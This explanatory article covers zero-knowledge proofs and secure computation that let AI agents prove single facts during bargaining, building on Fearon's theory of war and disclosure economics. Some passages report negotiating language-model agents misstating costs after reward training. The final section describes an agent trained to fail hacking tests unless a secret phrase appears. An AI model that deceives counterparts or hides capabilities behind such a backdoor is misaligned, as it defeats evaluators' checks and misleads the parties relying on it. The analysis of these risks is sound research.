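# Zero-knowledge proofs and secure computation for revealing single facts about an AI model

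## Private information, costly conflict and the two cryptographic tools

Zero-knowledge proofs and secure computation are cryptographic techniques for using a secret without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces another party that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Secure computation lets several parties compute a joint result from their separate secrets, with each party learning only the result. Andrew Yao described secure computation between two parties in 1982, and Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. Researchers now apply both techniques to machine-learning models, where the secret is the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input.

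One possible use involves AI agents, which are systems built on such models that act for a person or company over many steps. An agent in a dispute or negotiation might do better if the other side knew one fact about it, such as that it can carry out a certain task or that it will not pay more than a certain price. Simply claiming this would do little to convince the other side, because an agent would make the same claim if it were false. Revealing the agent's weights would be far more convincing, but it would reveal everything else as well. The usefulness of proving only that one fact depends on why bargaining breaks down, and the standard account of that comes from the study of war.

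### Why rational parties fight when both would rather settle

Whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to agree to them without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational leaders from doing so. In his illustration, two players divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to go to war, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of 100, less 20), and every split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, then A expects *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from a fight and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> is better for both than fighting.

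The ends of that range are the parties' reservation values, meaning the worst deal each party would accept rather than walk away or fight. The range itself is called the zone of possible agreement and contains the deals that both parties prefer to no deal. *PieArena* (2026), which ranks language-model agents on negotiation scenarios, starts from the same idea and sets each side's walk-away payoff equal to its best alternative outside the negotiation.

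The zone can be empty. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a buyer with reservation price *b* and a seller with reservation price *s* bargain over one indivisible item, and a zone exists only when *b* is at least *s*. Neither side sees the other's price, so neither knows whether a deal is possible. Fearon, by contrast, shows that a zone always exists in a dispute if there is a true probability of victory, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the parties can divide the prize finely (or make up the difference with money). The parties to such a dispute can be sure that a deal exists, but they may not know which terms both would accept.

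Suppose each of Fearon's two players is certain of winning. Each then values war at $80, so no split of $100 satisfies both. Fully rational players with the same information would not hold such beliefs, so at least one must know something the other does not. Sharing that information could help them avoid the war, which would benefit both. Fearon argues that the informed player still fails to share it because it wants good terms as well as peace, and so has a reason to exaggerate.

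### A prize of 100

In a small example, A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting costs each of them 10. A knows its own strength, but B knows only that A is either weak, with a 0.5 chance of winning a fight, or strong, with a 0.7 chance. B believes there is a 70% chance that A is weak. B makes one offer, and they fight if A rejects it.

| | A's chance of winning | What a fight is worth to A | What a fight is worth to B | Zone of possible agreement (A's share) |
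|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak A (70%) | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| Strong A (30%) | 0.7 | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 |

In both rows, the range of settlements both sides would accept is 20 wide, the combined cost of the fight. A accepts any offer that at least matches its value for fighting, so B has only two offers worth considering, 40 and 60. An offer between them persuades no more kinds of A than 40 does, and an offer below 40 makes even the weak A fight. Offering 60 satisfies both kinds of A and leaves B with 40 for sure. Offering 40 satisfies only the weak A, so B keeps 60 with probability 0.7 and gets 20 from a fight with probability 0.3, an average of 48. B therefore offers 40, and a fight happens 30% of the time.

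Neither side has miscalculated. B knows that a strong A will refuse, but takes the risk because the saving against a weak A outweighs it. Each fight wastes 20 of the 100, for an average loss of 6 once peaceful outcomes are counted. If B thought A was more likely to be strong than weak, it would offer 60 and avoid a fight. If B still put the chances at 70% weak and 30% strong, but a fight cost each side more than about 23, it would also choose an offer that both kinds of A accept. (At that cost the offer would be about 47 instead of 60, because a strong A settles for less when fighting costs it more.) Fearon's formal model behaves the same way, although the side making the demand is unsure of its opponent's costs rather than its strength. If the demander's own costs of war are small enough, its best demand carries some risk of war.

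### Talk is cheap and full disclosure is expensive

Now suppose A can speak before B makes the offer. If B believed A's claim to be strong, it would raise its offer from 40 to 60, so a weak A would make the claim too. B therefore learns nothing from the claim and still offers 40. Fearon proves a result of this kind for his model: when announcements have no direct effect on payoffs, the demand and the risk of war are the same as if nobody had spoken. The proof covers only cases where the demander does not choose at random among demands, and Fearon conjectures that the result extends to the rest. He also cites economists' work on bargaining games in which such announcements do help, so the result does not hold for all negotiation.

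He finds the pattern in the crisis of July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Governments in this position can back their words with acts, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. Such an act is informative only if a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to take it, often because it carries a real danger of war. The signal may therefore raise the risk of the war that its sender hopes to avoid.

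Japan's position before its war with Russia in 1904 comes closer to that of an agent with secret weights. Russian leaders believed that they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence and knew how a decade of reform had improved his army, thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct Russia's estimate by talking. The Russians had no reason to believe an announcement about the quality of Japanese forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have persuaded them but would have made the plan less likely to work. Japan would have needed a way to convince Russia of the odds without revealing the plan.

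Once an AI agent hands its weights to B, B can run the model privately, as often as it likes, and measure what it can do. B can also search for inputs that make it fail, find tasks it cannot manage, and test offers on the copy to find the lowest one the agent will take. The agent cannot undo the disclosure. *Conditional Recall* (2025) treats this as a general obstacle to cooperation, because efficient deals often need shared information but the recipient cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. Legal remedies are limited because non-disclosure agreements need monitoring and lawsuits after the fact, and a patent publishes what its owner wants to protect.

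### How far the account carries over to AI agents

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues brought this reasoning into AI research in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They cite Fearon for the point that conflicting interests give agents a reason to misrepresent their beliefs and intentions, and they note that players may ignore each other when communication is cheap talk. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that general progress in AI may not fix these failures, because they come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability. In the example above, for instance, a more intelligent B would still offer 40.

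Recent experiments with language models support the part of the argument about incentives. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded bargaining gains produced stronger but less honest negotiators. When both sides were trained together, outcomes favoured the seller instead of reaching a fair midpoint, and total welfare fell below that of the untrained agents. Another language model scored honesty using both sides' private information, so the size of the measured effect depends partly on that model's judgement. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller that contains a false claim about cost. It also reports Sonnet agents trying to accept deals that would lose them money even though they knew their own value or cost, a mistake that no proof about the other party would prevent. Both sets of experiments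 concern price negotiations. They are good evidence that agents misstate private facts when it benefits them, but much weaker evidence about how often AI agents would end up in costly conflict.

There are also doubts about the theory itself. Fearon knew of no clear case in the diplomatic record where leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because the other side stood firm, though his account of hidden military strength predicts this. He thought limits on reasoning might explain more of the disagreements about relative power than private information does. He found better evidence for private information about willingness to fight, since leaders often revise their views of an opponent's resolve. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining why a particular dispute turned violent is like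 explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, disclosing a fact can change the odds of a fight but cannot guarantee a settlement.

Fearon's other main cause of war is that one party cannot bind itself to keep a bargain later, so two parties may fight even if they agree completely about their relative strength. His leading case is a rising power that will be able to demand more next year and cannot credibly promise not to. Disclosure cannot solve this problem, because a proof of what is true today does not make that promise credible.

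Still, private information is a major cause of costly conflict, and until recently research on AI agents paid it little attention. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that earlier work on mutually transparent computer agents had concentrated on settings like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where no player has private information. Dafoe and colleagues saw an opportunity in cryptography, which increasingly lets owners of information allow others to use it for one narrow purpose while otherwise keeping it private. In the example, B would learn which row of the table it is in and nothing more.

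### Commitments

Before proving anything about a secret value, its owner first publishes a commitment, a short digest that hides the value but prevents the owner from changing it later. (In bargaining theory, "commitment" means a binding promise instead.) Suppose A wants to fix the number 60 today and reveal it tomorrow. A attaches a long random string to the 60 and feeds both into a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. A publishes the output. Tomorrow A reveals the 60 and the random string, and B repeats the calculation to check that the outputs match.

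The scheme must be hiding, meaning that B cannot tell before the reveal whether the digest commits A to 60 or 40. The random string is needed because without it B could hash every number from 0 to 100 and look for a match. The scheme must also be binding, meaning that A cannot later open the digest as some other number. To cheat, A would have to find a second input with the same output, and nobody knows how to do that for a good hash function. Both properties also hold for large secrets. A developer can hash billions of model weights to a 32-byte digest, and others can then ask for proofs about the committed weights.

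No commitment is both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If a digest reveals nothing, even to someone with unlimited computing power, then it can be opened as any value, and an owner with unlimited computing power could work out how. At least one of the two guarantees therefore depends on an assumption about which calculations are infeasible.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true. Completeness means that the verifier accepts if the statement is true and both parties follow the rules. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, whatever the prover tries. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Cryptographers define this last property precisely by requiring that the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation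 of the whole exchange without the prover, so the exchange cannot have taught it anything more.

For example, a prover might claim to know how to colour the countries on a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Some maps have no such colouring, and finding one for a large map can be very hard. In each round the prover swaps the colours at random, so that all the red countries might become blue, and sends the verifier a separate commitment to the colour of every country. The verifier picks one border. The prover opens the commitments for the two countries that share it, and the verifier checks that they contain two different colours.

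An honest prover passes every round. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must fail the check, so on a map with 12 borders the verifier has at least a one-in-twelve chance each round of picking a failing border. The prover cannot repaint a country after hearing the question, because the commitments are binding. After 240 rounds, a cheating prover's chance of passing every one is below one in a billion. The verifier sees only a random pair of different colours each round, which it could have generated itself. The unopened commitments hide the rest of the map, and the fresh shuffle prevents the verifier from combining answers from different rounds to work out the colouring.

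Cryptographers can translate any statement that a computer could quickly check, given the secret, into a colouring problem like this one. "The weights behind this digest give this answer to this question" is such a statement, so in principle a prover can establish it without showing the weights. In practice, provers would use methods far more efficient than colourings.

### Secure computation

Secure computation lets parties compute a joint function of their secrets and learn only its output. Its security is defined by comparison with an imaginary exchange, in which a fully trusted third party privately receives everyone's secrets, computes the agreed function, announces the result and forgets the rest. A protocol is secure if no participant can learn or do more in the real exchange, which has no third party, than in the imaginary one. With two parties, standard definitions usually make one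 exception, allowing whoever sees the result first to stop before the other gets it.

Suppose three firms want to know how many security incidents they had in total last year, but none will reveal its own figure. The figures are 4, 9 and 2. The firms agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum. The first firm splits its 4 into three random pieces, 37, 81 and 86, which add up to 204, or 04. The second splits 9 into 55, 20 and 34, and the third splits 2 into 11, 68 and 23. Each firm keeps one piece of its own number and sends one to each of the others. The first firm now holds 37, 55 and 11, which add up to 103, or 3. The other two get 69 and 43 in the same way. All three announce their subtotals, and 3 + 69 + 43 is 115, or 15, the correct total.

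No firm has seen enough pieces to work out another's figure. The first firm can still subtract its own 4 from the total and conclude that the other two had 11 incidents between them, but it would have learned that from the imaginary third party too. Secure computation hides the working but not what can be inferred from the answer. With only two firms, each could work out the other's figure from the total. A buyer and a seller would therefore do better to compute only whether the buyer's reservation price is at least as high as the seller's.

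### What each tool leaves unchecked

Secure computation combines several parties' secrets without checking that any of them is true. Suppose the third firm had 8 incidents but entered 2. The protocol runs as before and produces 15, which is wrong. A trusted third party adding up the firms' private numbers would also have announced 15, and the definition of security requires only that the protocol match this third party. Similarly, if A and B entered their strengths into a secure computation that returned a fair split, a weak A could enter 0.7 as easily as it could say "I am strong".

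A zero-knowledge proof has the opposite strengths. It certifies a statement about the prover's secret, so a weak A cannot prove that it is strong, provided that a computation on its weights can establish strength. But the verifier contributes no secret, so a proof alone cannot tell a buyer and a seller whether their two hidden prices overlap. It also cannot show that the committed data is true. A can prove that the number it committed to is at least 60, but it might still accept 55. Parties can combine the tools by requiring a proof that each input to a secure computation matches an earlier commitment. That stops A from entering a different number each time, though the number may have been false when A first committed to it.

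## How a proved fact changes a bargain

In the dispute over a prize of 100, B offered 40, a strong A refused, and the two fought 30% of the time. Suppose A can now give B a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "my chance of winning is at least 0.7", and assume for now that a computation on A's weights can establish this. Only a strong A can produce the proof, so B offers 60 to an A that gives it and 40 to any other. Each offer matches what that kind of A would get from fighting, so both kinds accept and nobody fights. B keeps 40 against a strong A and 60 against a weak one, so its average rises from 48 to 54, a gain equal to the average loss from the fights that no longer happen.

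All of the gain from settling goes to B. A strong A gets 60 whether it fights or proves its strength and settles, so it would not pay even a small fee to produce the proof. B has a reason to pay for the proof, since it keeps 40 instead of 20 when a strong A proves its strength. B could promise 65 to any A with a proof, but after seeing the proof B would do better to offer 60, so A should ignore the promise unless something binds B to it.

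The proof is worth more to A if A has some bargaining power. If the two sides equally split the 20 they save by not fighting, a strong A gets 70, the midpoint of its zone of possible agreement, and would pay up to 10 for the proof.

### Why silence gives a weak party away

If A offers no proof, B treats A as weak. Economists call this reasoning "unravelling". *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may keep quiet but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards.

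A seller with 100 apples will say so, since buyers would otherwise pay only for an average box. A silent seller must then have 99 or fewer, so a seller with 99 also gains by saying so. The same goes for 98, and so on down to the seller with an empty box, who has nothing to gain. Buyers who follow this reasoning conclude that a silent seller has no apples. They also take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven".

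Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. The buyer assumes that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom's version requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

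If these conditions hold for A and B, a weak A cannot keep its weakness private by declining to take part. Once B knows that a strong A could easily have proved its strength, B learns as much from a refusal as from a proof of weakness.

### When strong parties stay silent

Unravelling stops if the proof costs more than it is worth to A. With an equal split, the proof is worth 10 to a strong A, so if it costs 12 to produce, a strong A will stay silent and fight as before.

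A strong agent may also be unable to produce a proof. Suppose only half of strong agents have the software to do so, and B cannot tell which ones. The silent agents are now the weak ones (70% of all cases) and the strong ones without the software (15%). Because few silent agents are strong, B still offers 40 to a silent A, and fights fall only to 15%. If more than half of the silent agents were strong, B would offer 60 to all of them, and the weak ones would gain from B's uncertainty. DiGiovanni and Clifton credit Ronald Dye's 1985 work with the general point that information can stay hidden when nobody is sure who can disclose it.

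The effect of a proof also depends on who makes the offer. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases such as a buyer who can prove what a good is worth to her before the seller names a price. A buyer who proves her exact value gains nothing, because the seller then charges exactly that. The paper shows that unravelling need not happen in such settings. Many outcomes are possible, from full disclosure to none, and in its insurance example some outcomes leave the party with the evidence worse off than if it could not disclose at all. When B sets the offer, a strong A is in much the same position as the buyer.

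For an agent with secret weights, the most important obstacle is that disclosure may reveal more than the fact in dispute. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from earlier work on war, A also has a weak point in one of two places, and B thinks each place equally likely. B would gain from attacking the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so B will not attack on a guess. Inspectors who could confirm A's strength would also find the weak point. Suppose A would lose 15 if B attacked it there. A strong A that admits the inspectors gets an offer of 60 but then loses 15, which leaves it with 45. Fighting is worth 60 to A, so it turns the inspectors away and the two sides fight, even though inspection was free and B would have believed the result.

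### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting A attach conditions to its disclosure. In their model, each player has a type, which is all its private information (here, its strength and the location of its weak point), and all players start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is. Each player submits a device, such as a computer program, to act for it. A device can examine the other players' devices before deciding which players to disclose its owner's type to and what action to take. Disclosure is verifiable, so a player can withhold its type but cannot fake one.

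A's device might disclose only if B's device will offer a strong A 70 and not exploit the weak point. In that case, A gets 70 and B keeps 30, each 10 more than they would get from fighting. Without verifiable disclosure, the bargain would fail because a weak A would also claim to be strong.

The main result is a folk theorem, the game theorists' name for a result that describes all the payoffs that can arise in equilibrium when players can respond to each other's behaviour. In this model a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

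- **Feasibility:** some joint plan, which may involve chance, produces the payoffs.
- **Interim individual rationality:** each player, whatever its type, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others worked together to hold its payoff down, without telling it their types.

Any efficient outcome that passes the second test can therefore be achieved. The proof uses devices that check for deviations. If one player submits a device other than the planned one, the others disclose their types to each other, tell the deviator nothing, and act to keep its payoff low. Because the outcome passes the second test, the deviator does no better than it would by cooperating. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, for players who cannot verify each other's types, also requires that no type would gain by posing as another. That requirement rules out the bargain in which a strong A gets 70 and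 a weak A gets 50.

The theorem assumes that each player can read the other's device, be sure that this device controls what the other does, and bind itself to the result. It also assumes a source of randomness that all the players trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could meet these conditions. They also doubted that agents from different developers would understand each other's commitments, which may be hidden in the parameters of a neural network.

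The devices in the theorem cooperate only with the exact devices they expect, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a more flexible version as a computer program. It usually runs the other player's program and cooperates if that program would. With a small probability it cooperates without running the other program, which stops the two from simulating each other forever. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

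Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object that making agents reveal their source code may be impractical. In their alternative, each agent announces its next action, and the joint plan binds only if every agent then agrees to it. Agents trained this way earned higher rewards than several baselines in games that mixed cooperation and conflict. However, all agents in these games see the same state of the world, so the method does not address B's uncertainty about A's strength.

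A zero-knowledge proof can supply the verifiable disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem needs. In some disputes it can also remove the need for conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the work, consider an A that can reveal its strength without its weak point. A strong A can then do so without first asking B for a promise, because B learns nothing it can attack. Silence again identifies a weak A, and the fighting stops. (If B sets the offer, a strong A only breaks even, so it still needs some share of the savings to have a positive reason to disclose.)

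Conditional disclosure remains useful in other games. In one of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, two firms bid for a good that each values privately, and both pay their bids whether they win or lose. Even if the firms can prove their valuations for free, there is an equilibrium in which neither does and each wastes money trying to outbid the other. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher valuation can win with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing, which nearly doubles the gain each firm expects beforehand. This requires the losing firm to keep its promise not to bid, which a proof about valuations cannot enforce.

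### Choosing the threshold

With only two kinds of A, the threshold is easy to choose, since any figure above 0.5 and up to 0.7 separates them. Now suppose that A's chance of winning could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, that B considers every value equally likely, and that each side would still lose 10 points by fighting. For each extra point it offers, B loses one point to every A that would have accepted anyway, and gains 20 whenever the higher offer prevents a fight. The expected loss and gain are equal when the offer is accepted across a range of 20 percentage points, here from 0.5 to 0.7, and any stronger A fights.

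| What A can prove | Offer to an A with the proof | Offer to any other A | Which A's fight | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 60 | Above 0.7 (50%) | 65 | 25 |
| At least 0.6 | 70 | 50 | Above 0.8 (25%) | 66 | 29 |
| At least 0.7 | 80 | 60 | None | 70 | 30 |
| At least 0.8 | 80 | 60 | 0.7 to 0.8 (25%) | 66 | 29 |
| Exact strength | Strength × 100, less 10 | none | None | 60 | 40 |

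A single yes or no ends the fighting only if the threshold is 0.7, because that divides the possible strengths into two bands, each as wide as the two sides' combined cost of fighting, 20 points. When B thinks all strengths are equally likely, A therefore needs to reveal less as the cost of fighting rises. If a fight cost each side 20 instead of 10, B would offer enough to satisfy even the strongest A without any proof.

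The table also shows a reason for A to prefer proving a threshold to proving its exact strength. Full disclosure would end the fights, but A would get 60 on average, less than the 65 it gets with no proof. With a threshold, B must offer enough for the strongest A in the band to accept, so weaker As in the same band get more than they would by proving their exact strength.

This works best if the parties fix the question in advance. If A can choose any threshold, B would reason like Grossman's buyers, take "at least 0.7" to mean exactly 0.7, and offer 60 instead of 80. An A at 0.8 would then have to prove 0.8 to get more. A has the most reason to prove finer facts when it shares in the savings, because the strongest A in any band then gains by distinguishing itself from the others. Choosing a good threshold also requires a rough idea of what B believes and what each side would lose in a fight,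 and either may be private.

### When provable strength does harm

Proof of strength makes a threat credible even when the claim behind it is unfair. If the prize belonged to B from the start, the proof would raise the amount a strong A could take without a fight from 40 to 60. B is better off giving in than fighting, but an A that expected B to refuse would have had less reason to make the threat.

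Proofs can also cause fights that would not otherwise happen. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is strong. Without proofs, B offers 60 to everyone and nobody fights. Suppose instead that half of the strong agents can and do prove their strength. Of every 70 agents that offer no proof, 40 are weak and 30 are strong, so B offers them only 40, and the strong ones fight. The chance of a fight rises from zero to 30%. B's average payoff rises from 40 to 42, while a weak A gets 40 instead of 60.

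*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which disclosure harms the party it is meant to help. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. An AI that wants to help the defender knows the defender's strength and can disclose it publicly in a form the attacker can verify. The payoffs depend on the attacker's move and the defender's strength.

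| Attacker's move | Payoff to a strong defender | Attacker's payoff against a strong defender | Payoff to a weak defender | Attacker's payoff against a weak defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker does best on average with a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether it is strong or weak. With the AI, a strong defender gains from disclosing its strength, because an attacker who knows the defender is strong will not attack. The attacker therefore treats a failure to disclose as proof of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average falls from 2 to −3.5, since a strong defender gains 1 and a weak one loses 12. The attacker gains only 1 on average, so the two sides together are worse off.

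The AI cannot avoid this by deciding to stay silent, because it will want to speak whenever it finds that the defender is strong. Mattsson and colleagues note that the harm would disappear if the AI could bind itself to silence before learning the defender's type. Similarly, before learning how strong it is, an agent that feared this outcome would need to give up the ability to prove its strength.

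Private advice can backfire too. In another of their games, the defender can guess which of two states holds, but it would lose so much from a wrong guess that it declines to guess. The attacker plans for this, and the defender gets a payoff of 3. When an AI can privately tell the defender the answer, the attacker expects a correct guess and changes its move, which leaves the defender with 2. Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to prove that such games exist, so their results are not evidence of how common the harm would be in practice. The risk is greatest where, as in their first game, a strong party gains little from proving its strength and a weak party loses a lot when it cannot.

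## Which facts about a model can be written as a checkable statement

No computation on A's weights alone could establish A's chance of winning the dispute over a prize of 100, because that chance also depends on B's strength and the kind of fight they would have. The example assumed otherwise when a proof that A's chance was at least 0.7 ended the fighting. A has to replace that claim with a predicate, an exactly defined yes-or-no statement about a model that a verifier can check. One such predicate is "A's committed weights solve at least 160 of these 200 tasks", whereas "A is strong" is too vague to check.

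The claims that an agent might want to prove in a bargain take five logical forms.

| Form of the claim | Example in a bargain | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| One output on one input | A supplier shows that its quote came from the model the buyer tested, not a cheaper one | The committed weights give this output on this input |
| A score on a finite test | A contractor shows that its agent can do the work before the client agrees a price | The committed weights solve at least this many of these tasks |
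| A claim about all inputs | A seller shows that no message can make its agent reveal customers' data | The whole claim for very small networks, and only narrow versions of it for larger ones |
| A claim about training | A developer in a licence dispute shows that its model never trained on the other side's documents | The weights result from running a stated procedure on committed data |
| A claim about goals or a reservation value | A buyer shows that it will not pay more than 100 | Only substitutes, such as the model's output on an agreed question |

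The form of a claim largely determines how much work it takes to prove. A claim about one output requires a proof about one run of the model, and a claim about a test score requires a proof covering one run per task. A claim about all inputs covers more runs than anyone could carry out, so proving it requires a method that avoids running the model on every input.

### One output on one input

The simplest statement has the form "the weights with this digest give this output on this input". The verifier knows the digest, the input, the output and the model's architecture (the arrangement and size of its layers), while the weights stay secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this task verifiable inference. The statement must also specify everything else that affects the output, including the source of randomness, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

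This predicate can show which model is running. Suppose an independent evaluator tests a supplier's model and publishes the results. If each answer a client receives comes with a proof that ties it to the tested model's digest, the client knows that the results apply to the model it is using. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, proving which version of a model is running appears both feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

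A proof of this kind does not show that the output is true. If A proves that its weights produced the sentence "I am strong", that does not show that A is strong, because the developer of a weak A could train or prompt it to write the same thing. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a valid proof of inference also does not show how much computation the model really needs.

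When an agent looks up a price on the web or asks a person for a judgement, its output depends on more than its weights and input. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that zero-knowledge proofs cannot cover every computation that relies on such outside answers, even if the prover and verifier may work for much longer than the computation takes. The paper proves this in the random oracle model, a standard idealisation in which everyone can consult the same perfectly random function. The impossibility result no longer applies if the outside source cryptographically signs each answer. A zero-knowledge proof then covers what the source said, and the verifier has to decide whether to trust the source.

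### Scores on a test

To prove a test score, the prover runs the model on each task, grades the answers and counts the successes, all inside the proof. The grading must be a computation, such as comparing an answer with a key or running a program to see whether it works. If a person grades the answers, the grades come from outside the proof, and that person would have to sign them.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration for many types of model in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They proved each answer separately, attached the digest of the weights to every proof, and combined the proofs into a certificate of the model's performance. Their examples were small, including classifiers of handwritten digits and a small language model run on a sample of programming problems.

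A developer can prove a model's score on a test by publishing a bundle of proofs, one for each answer. Anyone can then recalculate the score and check other things, such as whether a face-recognition model does worse on some groups of people. But the bundle also exposes every answer, and a competitor could train a copy of the model on them. A further proof on top of the others can keep the answers private and reveal only the score, which suits an agent that wants to disclose one fact.

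South and colleagues designed their certificates for public test data. A developer who knows the tasks before committing to the weights can train the model on them, or even store all the answers in the weights. A valid proof of a perfect score would then be no evidence of skill.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, address this through the order of events:

1. The auditor chooses a way of scoring the model and the range of scores it will accept.
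2. The trainer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test inputs and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the committed model on these inputs and proves the score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the score is in the range.

The trainer learns the inputs too late to adjust the weights to them. Liang and colleagues calculate that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer could get a false score accepted with a probability of about one in 10<sup>38</sup>. The score usually measures how well the model predicts the next word of a text, but the auditor can choose another, such as the gap in performance between two groups or how often the model refuses harmful requests. Liang and colleagues have not yet audited a real trained model this way. They timed the separate operations on synthetic numbers of the right size and added up the times.

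In *zkLLMPoT* the auditor picks the inputs. If B did this in a dispute with A, it could pick tasks that it expects A to fail and then insist that A is weak. A would prefer easy tasks. A neutral method is to agree on a large pool of tasks, or on a program that generates them, and let chance make the selection. Each party commits to a secret random number, both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which tasks A must attempt. Neither can steer the result, since each has fixed its number before seeing the other's. (A party could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the selection, so the rules should treat a refusal as a loss.)

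A's developer has to commit to the weights before the test inputs are drawn from the pool. Ideally the developer has not seen the pool either, unless it is so large that training on it amounts to learning the skill. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of the non-profit OpenMined discussed audits in which the developer's model and the evaluator's tests both stay private. In *zkLLMPoT*, by contrast, the trainer sees the inputs once the test begins, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model.

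### What 160 out of 200 shows

Suppose A claims to solve 80% of the tasks in the pool, and the parties agree that A passes if it solves at least 160 of 200 fresh tasks. If A's true success rate is 70%, it will solve 140 on average and reach 160 only about 0.1% of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a quick upper limit on this chance. If *n* scores are independent and each lies between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by *t* or more is at most *e*<sup>−2*nt*²</sup>. Here *n* is 200 and *t* is 0.1, so the limit is *e*<sup>−4</sup>, or 1.8%. This is much looser than the exact figure of 0.1%, but it also holds when tasks earn partial credit, whereas the exact figure requires every task to be pass or fail.

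Passing does not prove that A's true rate is 80%. A model with a true rate of 75% passes about 6% of the time, so passing is much stronger evidence against a true rate of 70% than against 75%. A model whose true rate is exactly 80% reaches the pass mark of 160 only 54% of the time, so A could easily fail even if its claim is true. The parties can reduce this risk by setting the pass mark below the claimed rate, and they can use more tasks to make weaker models less likely to pass.

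| Number of tasks | Pass mark | Chance that a 70% model passes | Chance that an 80% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 (80%) | 0.1% | 54% |
| 200 | 150 (75%) | 7% | 97% |
| 800 | 600 (75%) | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that A takes the test once. A could commit to 1,000 slightly different models that all have a true rate of 70%, take a fresh 200-task test with each, and show B only one that reached 160. The chance that at least one model reaches 160 is about 60%. B therefore needs to know how many tests A has taken, and should set a higher pass mark if there have been many.

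A proved score also applies only to the kind of task that was in the pool. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text cut a model's error in predicting such text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised the error on its original training text from 1.19 to 1.63. The proof can change B's offer in the dispute over the prize only if B believes that the tasks resemble the fight. The parties might agree on simulated contests against a fixed opponent of about B's strength. The proof can show how many contests A won, but B has to judge whether a real fight would go the same way.

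### Why success sets a floor but failure sets no ceiling

A high score on fresh tasks is good evidence that the model can do at least that well, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it cannot do better. The model may have failed on purpose, or received a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. Someone may later find a prompt that raises the score without changing the weights.

Suppose A and B are negotiating a truce, and B will relax its defences only if A's agent cannot break into B's computers. A commits to the agent's weights, runs it on 200 fresh hacking tasks, and proves that it solved none of them. However, A's developer could have trained the agent to fail all hacking tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Committing to the weights before seeing the tasks stops a weak agent from appearing strong, but it does not prevent this deception, because a model can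 be trained to fail tasks it has never seen.

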